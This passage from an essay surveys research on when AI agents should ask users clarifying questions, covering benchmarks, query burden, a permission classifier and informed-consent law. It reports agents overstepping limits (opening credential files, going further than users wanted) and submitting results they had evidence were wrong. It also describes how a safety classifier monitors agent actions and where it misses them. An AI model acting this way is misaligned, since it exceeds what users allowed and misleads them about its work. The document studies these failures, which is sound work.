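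The tasks originally had complete instructions. Trained annotators planted three to five gaps in each by removing a necessary detail, making it ambiguous or contradicting it. For example, one task is to find the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races, but the instructions don't define "quick". Another is about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

The annotators kept the missing details in a separate list. An agent could question a simulated colleague, a language model with access to that list. If a question matched one of the gaps, the agent received the missing detail. Otherwise, it received only a message that its question was irrelevant.

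The researchers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing a common default, such as retrying a failed connection three times. They also checked that models almost always failed without the simulated colleague and that at least one model usually succeeded when it had all the details.

Many of the gaps became visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task and ask questions but couldn't look at the database, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had full access. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

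The table gives the main results. A model passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of three attempts. Recall is the share of planted gaps the model asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that match a gap.

| Task and model | Passed with all details | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
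| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

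The fall in pass rates makes the models look worse at asking than they were, because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps will find all four only about 13% of the time. Recall, the share of gaps an agent asks about, is a fairer measure, but it was still low. In the software tasks, no model in the table asked about more than 37% of the gaps.

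Trinh and colleagues suggest that models missed more gaps in software because they know so much about ordinary programming and filled the gaps with common practice, even where it was wrong for the task. General knowledge can therefore discourage an agent from asking, as well as help it choose a question. The assistant with the holiday photograph could make the same mistake if it knew that most parents are happy to share such pictures and assumed that one particular mother was too.

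Some agents noticed a problem and carried on. The researchers used a language model to sort failed runs by cause, and it attributed 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's failed database runs to the agent pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. In eight of these, the agent could have asked for help but submitted its result despite clear evidence that it was wrong. Better detection of problems wouldn't have been enough in those cases.

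Newer models have done better, though not uniformly. Trinh and colleagues also report that GPT-5.5 found 53% of the gaps across both kinds of task, up from 25% for GPT-5.4, and that its pass rate on software tasks rose from 1% to 32%. Claude Opus 4.7 found 50%, compared with 49% for its predecessor. Both companies have released further models since. Because the share of gaps found can double in one generation, these figures may be a poor guide to the latest agents.

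The test is also limited to planted gaps that prevent the agent from completing its task correctly, so none of them is merely a side effect that somebody would mind. An agent that asked whether its query would expose patients' private records would learn only that the question was irrelevant, unless the annotators had thought of it. The collapse argument is mainly about side effects like these, which don't stop a task from succeeding.

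### Missing goals and missing limits

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It uses seven versions of each of 48 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or preparing a sales report. One version is complete. The others omit or state vaguely the goal, the context (for example, which data source to use) or the limits on what the agent may do.

The researchers tested five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek v4 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM-5.3), each in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. With complete instructions, agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and respected its limits in 98.7%. The table shows the results when they removed one kind of information.

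| Missing information | Agent asked | Task finished | Limits respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Limits | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

Agents asked for clarification roughly six times as often when their instructions left out the goal as when they left out the limits. An agent can finish a job without knowing what to avoid, but not without knowing what to produce. This fits Ji and colleagues' explanation that agents ask when they need a fact to choose an action. The wisher in Yudkowsky's essay also keeps forgetting to mention limits.

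However, the 4.7% figure partly reflects how the researchers wrote the instructions. In the complete version of one scheduling task, the instruction forbids opening protected files, and the tool that opens them carries a warning that they contain credentials. The version without limits omits both the ban and the warning and tells the agent to use any "validation material that appears useful", so a human assistant might well open the files too.

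The versions with ambiguous limits are a fairer test. In the scheduling task, for example, a general ban on retrieving secret material remained, but the tool descriptions made the protected files sound useful. Across all tasks with ambiguous limits, agents asked in only 5.8% of runs and respected the limits in 46.6%.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of an answer. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced that run with the same agent's results on the complete instructions. When the goal was missing, the share of runs that finished the task within its limits rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the limits were missing, it rose only from zero to 3.2%, because the agents had rarely asked.

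The harness again affected how often agents asked. When instructions were incomplete, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with averages of 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. The same five models ran in all four, so a low rate of asking isn't a fixed property of a model.

### Can training improve the questions?

If agents already know enough about people but don't use that knowledge, training might teach them to use it. Three groups have tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

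Trinh and colleagues trained the model Qwen3 32B on 120 of their tasks. It earned 0.3 points for each question that matched a planted gap and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one is worth 0.55 points, so asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of finding one is above about 15%. The researchers had therefore decided both which questions count and how much to penalize a wasted one.

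Training improved recall, precision and the pass rate on tasks the model hadn't seen. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking in software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve by itself, rather than learning separate rules for each subject.

This is encouraging, since a model that had only memorized which database terms tend to need a definition wouldn't improve on the software tasks. But annotators planted the gaps in both sets of tasks according to the same rules, and the agent asked the same simulated colleague in both, so part of what the model learned may be how to spot a planted gap.

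*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind AM-Bench, rewards a question for its effect on the agent's score instead of for matching a list. From the same point in a conversation, the method runs the agent forward several times with a particular question and several times without it. The question's value is the difference between the two average scores. If the agent books equally good trips either way, the question has no value, even if the answer revealed a lot about the traveller. A small additional model learns to predict these differences and recommends a question only when it predicts that asking will improve the score.

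In tests with a small model, Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings. On travel planning, it scored 63.7%, compared with 26.7% for the untrained model and 50.5% for the best other method. The gains were smaller in the two settings held out of training. In one of them, CLEAT scored 57.7%, compared with 49.1% for the untrained model and 54.9% for the best other method.

The researchers also tried guiding the training towards the most informative questions, but on airline and telecom tasks the agents then did worse than with no guidance. As with the breakfast picture, the most informative question wasn't always the most useful. Even with CLEAT, the agent dealt with every missing point only 34.9% of the time in a test of requests with missing information.

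### Recovering the details of a picture

The breakfast picture comes from an MIT-led study in which M R and colleagues trained an assistant to ask about images. They split detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details and hid between one and 15 from each. A language model then wrote a short request from the remaining details. The assistant, based on Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the whole description, and its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final version.

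When the assistant had to ask exactly as many questions as there were hidden details, training raised its recovery of those details from 27.7% to 78.2%. When they asked no questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so the improvement came from better questions and better use of the answers, not from better guesses about what pictures usually contain.

The comparison is not quite equal because the trained assistant asked longer questions. In tests with a fixed number of questions, training lengthened each question by an average of 22 to 37 words, and the answers also grew longer. A longer question can draw out more information, even if the researchers meant each question to cover a single detail.

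The trained assistants also stopped too early when they could decide how many questions to ask. They asked 0.5 to 4.8 fewer questions on average than when the number was fixed, depending on the version and on how patient the simulated user was, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. They still did far better than the untrained model, which rarely asked anything when it had the choice.

The training method probably explains some of this. M R and colleagues fixed the number of questions during training, so the assistant was rewarded for asking well but never practiced deciding when to stop. An agent needs both skills, because one that asks a good question about the letters can still throw out the diaries in the next box if it has already decided that it knows enough.

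The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image that would match it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. Each person did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one.

People answered 2.81 questions per round on average from the trained assistant and 4.90 from the untrained one. Rounds with the trained assistant were also shorter, at 440 seconds compared with 534, although the conversations contained more words. The questions and answers improved the match between the finished image and the photograph by 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and the researchers didn't measure whether people were happier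 with the result.

This shows that an assistant can learn from simulated users and then ask real people more useful questions. But these people could look at the photograph throughout, so they always had a definite answer. Someone who wants a storage room cleared may not have decided what to keep, and may not realize that a box contains anything they need to decide about.

### Who chose what mattered?

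The improvement on new kinds of task suggests that noticing gaps is partly a general skill. An agent can learn to tell apart what it can look up, what it can safely assume and what only the user knows. It could use that skill almost anywhere, without learning it again for each thing people care about.

But in all three studies, someone had already decided which details mattered and built that decision into the reward. The HiL-Bench annotators listed the gaps. CLEAT used the scoring rules of existing tests, and its designers also supplied a fixed method for listing possible questions. In the image study, people wrote the descriptions and a language model rated the importance of each detail. The researchers hid highly rated details more often, so the assistant practised mainly on those.

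Training on these rewards could also make an agent less willing to ask about anything its designers didn't foresee, even as it gets better at finding the gaps they planned. Suppose an agent trained like the one in HiL-Bench is cleaning up a database and asks whether anyone still needs the records of former patients. If the annotators hadn't listed this as a gap, the agent would lose 0.1 points, just as it would for a silly question. In CLEAT, a question about something the score ignores can't raise the score, and it may use up a turn that the agent needed for its task.

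The designers don't have to anticipate every case, since the trained models found gaps in tasks they had never seen, but they do have to include the right kinds of concern in training. UnderSpecBench suggests that current training leaves out potential damage, and Ji and colleagues propose rewarding agents for more caution as an action becomes broader or harder to undo. Someone would then need to specify roughly how serious different kinds of damage are, which takes broad knowledge of human values but not a record of what each user would decide.

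A more demanding test would leave one kind of human concern out of training. For example, researchers could reward an agent for asking about money and property, then see whether it asks before revealing a private medical record. If it did, it would be combining a general habit of asking with what it already knew about people, and its designers could supply much less knowledge of human values. The three training studies tested transfer to new tasks and new kinds of work, but none tested transfer from one kind of human concern to another.

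## How many questions can a person be asked?

Suppose the owner of the storage room has 30 objects left to sort. If each object's value to her doesn't depend on the others, an assistant can find out what to keep with 30 yes-or-no questions. But she may want the teapot only if she also keeps its lid. If her wishes can depend on pairs of objects, the assistant has 435 pairs to consider as well. If they can depend on any combination, without any pattern, the assistant has over a billion combinations to consider and can't infer her opinion of one from her opinion of another.

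| What her wishes may depend on | Values to learn | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Each object separately | 30 | 5 minutes |
| Single objects and pairs | 465 | 78 minutes |
| Any combination | 1,073,741,823 | 340 years |

The case in the last row is easier than it looks if she already knows her favourite combination, because she can list the objects in it. But the assistant needs to know more if that combination is impossible, perhaps because it won't fit in the van, or if somebody else wants some of the same objects.

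Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, studied the case where two or more people want the same things. Suppose two sisters are dividing the room's contents and want the division with the greatest total value to them. Nisan and Segal prove that any procedure guaranteed to find this division must also find prices at which each sister would choose exactly the share she gets. If the sisters' preferences are unrestricted, every combination of objects may need its own price. The sisters may therefore have to communicate as much as it would take to describe one sister's preferences completely, which is 2^L − 1 numbers for L objects.

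The result holds even if both sisters are honest, and accepting a slightly worse division doesn't help much. To guarantee anything better than giving the whole collection to whichever sister values it more, they still need communication that grows exponentially with the number of objects.

Nisan and Segal conclude that people can avoid this burden only if their preferences are known in advance to have some structure. If the objects are 30 identical chairs, 30 numbers describe how much a sister values each possible quantity of them, and far less information is enough for a nearly perfect division. But some plausible assumptions are too weak. Even if each extra object is worth less to a sister the more she already has, finding the best division can take an exponential amount of communication.

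The number of questions depends on what the assistant can assume about how people value things. Broad knowledge of human values, such as knowing that teapots go with their lids and letters with their replies, might let it ask about a dozen pairs instead of 435. The proof that asking can become rare relied on a similar assumption. If the assistant's assumptions are wrong, it will ask few questions and misunderstand her. It might never ask whether she wants a chipped cup kept with the photograph of her father holding it.

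### Which side effects are worth a question?

An assistant can also ask fewer questions by working out which answers would affect its plans. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch on the far side of an office. The robot knows how every route would change the office, but not whether its user minds a dirty carpet, a moved box or an open door. It treats any change it is unsure about as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

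The robot first finds the features worth asking about:

1. It plans as if it could change everything it is unsure about. The quickest route crosses the carpet, so it lists the carpet.
2. It rules out the carpet and plans again. The best route now involves moving a box and opening a door, so it lists those too.
3. It keeps ruling out combinations of the listed features and planning again, until no new feature turns up.

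The robot ends up asking about the carpet, two boxes and one door. It doesn't ask about a third box or another door, because no answer would lead it to disturb them. It can work this out from facts about routes, without knowing what the user cares about.

The robot then chooses which of these features to ask about when it can ask only a few questions. Its regret is the amount by which a different set of questions could have led to a better plan. It picks the set whose largest possible regret is smallest:

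> Regret = value of the best plan after other questions − value of the best plan after these questions

Suppose the robot already knows a slow but safe route, and the other routes would save the following illustrative times.

| Route | What it changes | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 16 minutes |
| Past the first box | First box and door | 14 minutes |
| Past the second box | Second box and door | 13 minutes |
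| Around all the boxes | Door | 10 minutes |

If the robot can ask about only one feature, it should choose the carpet. At worst, the user forbids the carpet but would have allowed the door, and the robot misses a saving of 10 minutes. If it asked about the door instead, it could miss a saving of 16 minutes. With two questions, it should ask about the carpet and the door. At worst, the user then forbids the carpet but would have allowed both the door and the first box, so the robot saves 10 minutes instead of 14.

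Unlike the value-of-information rule, this method doesn't require the robot to estimate how likely the user is to object. A badly chosen question can waste time but can't make the robot's plan unsafe, because the robot changes nothing on its list without permission. In 1,500 simulated trials, Zhang and his co-authors found that their method had the greatest advantage over simpler ones when there were many relevant features and the robot could ask about only some of them.

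Sometimes the robot doesn't know any safe route at the start. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) gives an example with two routes. Both would change one shared feature, which the user has a 50% chance of allowing. Each would also change one feature of its own, which the user has a 60% chance of allowing. If the robot asks about the shared feature first, it needs 1.7 questions on average to find a safe route or show that there isn't one, because a "no" rules out both routes. If it starts with a feature the user is more likely to allow, it needs 2.24 on average.

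In both papers, the designers supply the list of features, and the 2020 paper also assumes that the human understands them. The robot is cautious only about what is on the list. If the list includes doors but not the cat, the robot may ask whether it can leave a door open, and the user may agree without realizing that the cat will get out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents that don't know about a side effect, such as one that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. It proposes learning from the user's feedback or changing the agent's surroundings. Choosing questions carefully therefore reduces their number only after somebody has listed the things that might matter.

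### When people stop reading the questions

Query burden is the time, attention and patience that questions take from the principal. By default, Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests.

A 93% approval rate doesn't show that people had stopped paying attention, because a perfectly careful user would also have approved 93% of the requests if 93% were harmless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, researchers would need to know how they responded to dangerous ones.

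Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work. At one point in each session, the company replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

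Fatigue probably explains the decline, but it can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Making each question easier to understand might therefore help more than asking fewer questions. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because, in an artificial environment, their mistakes couldn't damage anything of their own. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its own alternative.

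Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of individual permission requests by August 2026 but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. They may have rejected many of those plans because they wanted something different, not because they saw a danger. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with one question about a whole plan than with dozens about single commands.

If people become less attentive as questions accumulate, asking more can make an agent less safe. In the earlier example of 1,000 choices, the agent caught 8 of the 10 important ones by asking 18 questions with the high threshold, and 9.9 by asking 208 with the low one. If the principal recognizes 17% of the real problems among 18 questions but only 5% among 208, she would prevent about 1.4 mistakes with the high threshold and 0.5 with the low one. A fixed penalty for each question, like the one in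 the value-of-information rule, doesn't account for how each question can make later answers less reliable.

People may also turn questions off if they get too many. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

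### Moving the judgment into a filter

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, has a separate classifier check an agent's actions in place of the user. Some actions skip this check, including reading files and editing the project's own files, since the user can review those edits later. For the rest, a quick first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one blocked. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

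When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. The user therefore hears about far fewer actions, and the classifier largely determines which ones.

This moves the value judgment from the user to the classifier, which has to assess how serious a deletion would be, who else it might affect and whether the user has already agreed to it. Its default instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security and changing other people's work. These rules amount to a rough list of what software companies care about, and users can add to it.

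Using broad knowledge of this kind, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment and far outperformed the testers. It stopped 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had stopped. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

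The classifier did worse at judging what a particular user had agreed to. An earlier Anthropic test used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The first stage missed 6.6% of them and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage reduced unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

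A filter can make a question unnecessary when nearly everyone would give the same answer. When answers would differ, it has to detect that the user hasn't already answered and pass the question on. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Telling an agent that its user is busy

Designers can also tell an agent how much its questions burden the user and let it decide when to ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing necessary information from long tasks and letting agents question a simulated user who had it. They added different notes about the user to the instructions of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without asking questions, the model passed 39.3% of the checkpoints in one set of tasks. The table shows how much its questions added to that score.

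| What the model read about its user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 186 | 23.3 |
| Sitting with it, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy, so interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

The model asked fewer than half as many questions when told the user was busy as when told the user was waiting. It was also more selective with the busy user, where each question added about 0.13 points on average. With no note about the user, it asked 62 more questions, which added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 each. When told the user was waiting, it asked another 80, which added only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 each.

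Telling an agent how much its questions burden the user can therefore change its behaviour without further training. But the note for the busy user included an instruction to guess about minor details, so the model had to judge which details were minor. The test measured only whether the agent completed its tasks, and a detail that is minor for the task, such as which old files to delete to make room, may matter a lot to the user.

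Models also differed greatly in how often they asked questions without any note. On the same set of tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On software repairs, the figures were 81% and zero. Developers have since released newer versions of both models. The number of questions can understate the burden on the person, because the most common fault Pu and colleagues found was packing several questions into one.

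### Asking before the answer loses its value

A question is worth less once the agent has done work that depends on the answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

> Value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work already committed)

If 60% of an agent's actions so far depended on a wrong guess about the goal, the right answer is worth at most 40% of what it would have been worth at the start. It may be worth less, since the agent also has to sort out the confusion.

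To measure this, Gulati and colleagues gave agents the missing information at fixed points instead of waiting for them to ask. They set these points relative to the usual length of a run with complete instructions, and did more than 6,000 runs across 84 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks in one benchmark that agents completed in at least one of three attempts, split by whether the instructions left out the goal or an input, such as which file to use.

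| When the agent got the missing information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through a run. Information about inputs lost value more slowly, probably because agents could find out some of it by exploring, but receiving it near the end did more harm than good. But in software repairs, agents that learned about missing limits 90% of the way through still succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for agents that never learned about them.

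Agents left to decide when to ask about goals asked too late or not at all. In 300 further sessions, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, typically halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent can't ask all its questions at the beginning, because in HiL-Bench many gaps became visible only during the work. It could ask about the goal before starting and about other things as they come up. A question about a harmful side effect only has to come before the action that would cause it. For example, asking whether to delete a database is as useful just before the deletion as an hour earlier, but useless afterward.

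### What developers tell their models

Developers have written their own rules about when a model should ask. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes the changes in detail in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). A model should check when it expects the person might not endorse a request on reflection, or when the person might want a new opportunity that has come up. It should also seek clarification when needed or suggest safer alternatives.

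In one of OpenAI's examples, a user might regret sending an angry email. The model can mention this, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. Like Herd's employee, who asks before arranging the boss's holiday, the model leaves the choice to the person even when it is fairly sure of the answer.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on the time lost by waiting for answers. It says Claude should ask when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous, but should look for ways to avoid stopping on long tasks. For example, Claude can pose a question and work on something else in the meantime, or make choices that people can easily see and reverse. Claude should be especially careful just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile.

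The two approaches would lead to different questions. OpenAI's rule about regret covers an ordinary email, even though it destroys nothing, while Anthropic's advice about destructive actions would apply more clearly to a database. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now lets users override its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, so someone tired of such warnings could tell the model to stop giving them.

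Neither company sets a maximum number of questions. A model following OpenAI's rule has to recognize what people tend to regret, and one following Anthropic's has to recognize which losses people would want a chance to prevent.

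## Can people answer questions about consequences they do not understand?

An agent can ask about the right consequence at the right time and still get an answer it shouldn't rely on. The person may not understand the facts, may understand them but misjudge how she would feel about the result, or may have no settled preference to report. A clearer explanation can correct a mistake about the facts, but it does less to correct a wrong prediction of her own feelings, and it can't reveal a preference that doesn't exist yet.

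Doctors have long dealt with this problem, because they describe risks to patients who know much less medicine than they do. The law requires them to get informed consent, which means the patient agrees after learning what the treatment involves. Armstrong compared Shah's proposal to this process.

### Which risks must a doctor mention?

In 1959, a 19-year-old clerk named Jerry Canterbury had spinal surgery for back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, hadn't told him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Spence testified that mentioning the risk might discourage patients from having surgery they needed.

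In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), Judge Robinson considered it unrealistic to expect doctors to discuss every risk, however remote. He thought patients would be best served if doctors disclosed whatever the particular patient would find significant, but a doctor could hardly know that. Robinson instead required doctors to disclose "material" risks, which are those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant when deciding on the treatment. Even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be material, but doctors needn't mention dangers that most people know about, such as infection.

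The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (Kerr and Reed, 2015). Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and just over five feet tall, and her baby was large. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her doctor didn't mention this risk. The baby's shoulder stuck during the birth, depriving him of oxygen for 12 minutes, and he has cerebral palsy. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

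A doctor has to apply this test before offering the patient a choice, and can't do so without some understanding of what patients care about, which supports the critics of asking. But the test only requires the doctor to recognize that a risk might matter to the patient, so Spence didn't need to know whether Canterbury would accept a risk of paralysis. Broad knowledge of human values is enough to predict what a reasonable person would find significant, and the doctor can add whatever he has learned about the individual.

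Robinson also separated two kinds of judgment, much like the filters for fact and value. A court usually needs medical experts to say what dangers a treatment carries, but ordinary witnesses can help it decide whether those dangers matter to a patient. Kerr and Reed added that percentages alone can't settle whether a risk is material, because that also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, what she hopes to gain and what else she could do.

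McLellan knew what her patients cared about. She didn't mention the risk because she expected nearly all diabetic women who heard about it to ask for a caesarean, and she thought this would be bad for them. More knowledge of human values wouldn't have changed her behaviour. An agent with its own view of what is best for people might likewise avoid a question because it can predict the answer. Kerr and Reed allow a doctor to withhold a risk if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but not to prevent a choice the doctor disagrees with.

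Montgomery had said she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan testified that she would have explained the danger of shoulder dystocia if Montgomery had asked about specific risks. But a patient can't ask about a complication she has never heard of.

### How much do patients understand?

Hearing about a risk doesn't guarantee understanding it. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of people who had been asked to consent to medical research, for themselves or for their children. About 76% understood that they could leave the study at any time, and 67% understood the risks and side effects. Only 55% could name at least one risk, and 52% understood that chance would decide which treatment they got. Understanding hadn't improved in 30 years. Some participants had probably understood and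 then forgotten, since several studies questioned them months or years later.

People also misjudge their own understanding. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested people's knowledge with questionnaires. In one, 51.4% of 105 Argentine patients rated their knowledge of a trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested, so at least 37% overestimated their knowledge. If an agent had asked these patients "Do you understand?", many would have said yes. It would learn more by asking them to describe what the plan would do.

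Better explanations help people understand consequences. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* describes a study of 160 knee surgery patients, in which adding a form written for the particular operation raised understanding of one procedure from 57% to 81%. In a randomized trial with 100 prostate patients, a procedure-specific form helped patients estimate their chance of needing another operation more accurately, but made no difference to their estimates of the benefits. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, people averaged 6.81 out of 8 on a test about a standardized consent scenario.

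Many people who don't grasp the facts probably could with more help, and an AI might be good at providing it. It could adapt the explanation to each person and check repeatedly what they had understood. But each question would then take longer, which adds to the query burden. Just giving people more information wouldn't be enough. Kerr and Reed say that a doctor doesn't fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information".

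### Knowing the facts but misjudging the feeling

Affective forecasting is predicting how one will feel. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tested how well people predict what their mood would be with kidney failure. They recruited 49 patients who needed a machine to filter their blood three times a week, and 49 healthy people matched to them by age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments and asked them to rate their current mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

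The patients were mostly in a good mood. Their average was 0.70 and the healthy group's was 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The healthy people then read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated how they would feel living it. Their average estimate was −0.38, which means they expected to be unhappy on balance.

The healthy people apparently made this error because they failed to foresee how far they would adapt. They probably didn't lack the facts. The description they read seems to have been fair, since the patients read it too and estimated a mood from it close to their estimate for a typical week of their own. Patients made a similar mistake in the other direction, thinking their average mood would have been 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the healthy group's.

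Only about a third of the patients the researchers approached took part, though those who declined reported similar moods. Mood is also only part of what people value. Someone might reasonably dread dialysis because it would interfere with her work, even if she expected to be cheerful. But Riis and colleagues warn that people who underestimate their ability to adapt may be too reluctant to accept useful treatment.

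Wilson and Gilbert (2005) list similar errors in predictions about romantic break-ups and failure to get tenure. Students who had never had a break-up expected to rate their happiness at 3.9 out of 7 two months after one, while students who had recently been through one rated theirs at 5.4, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. But single students predicted quite accurately how happy they would be in a relationship.

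Psychologists disagree about the size of the error. Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that people overestimate how long a feeling will last, but predict its initial strength better than earlier research had suggested. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis had left out contrary studies and misclassified others. Levine and colleagues answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the suggested corrections didn't change the pattern. People seem to predict their feelings about an event better than their feelings in general. An agent could therefore ask about the event, but a decision about dialysis depends largely on what life in general would be like.

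If people exaggerate how much a loss will hurt, they will tend to refuse plans they could have lived with. For an agent asking about side effects, this is the safer error. But *Decision-making strategies* notes that people also tend to be too optimistic about whether bad events will happen to them, which would make them accept too much risk. It also reports that people's estimates of life with an illness improve when researchers get them to think about how they might adapt. An agent could do the same, but it would then be influencing the answers it collects.

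### Preferences that don't exist yet

Some experiences are so unlike any other that people can't know what they are like without having them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these experiences epistemically transformative in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives her example of tasting a durian, a fruit that people either love or despise. Someone who has never tried one can learn that it smells like dead rats and still not know whether she would like the taste.

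Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences. Falling in love can be both epistemically and personally transformative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Arvan's *Transformative Experiences* lists having a first child and becoming a vampire among Paul's other examples.

Suppose an agent could offer a man who loves solitude a treatment that would make him sociable. He would refuse it now but be glad of it afterward. The agent might predict both answers correctly and still not know which to follow. More knowledge of the man wouldn't obviously help, because the question is which of his two sets of preferences should count.

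Other people's reports can partly make up for a lack of experience. The healthy people in the dialysis study would have predicted their mood better from the patients' average mood than from their own imagination. An average is less useful for predicting whether someone will like durian, since people's reactions to it differ so much. And nobody can report on an unprecedented situation, such as those Armstrong's two AI designs would lead to.

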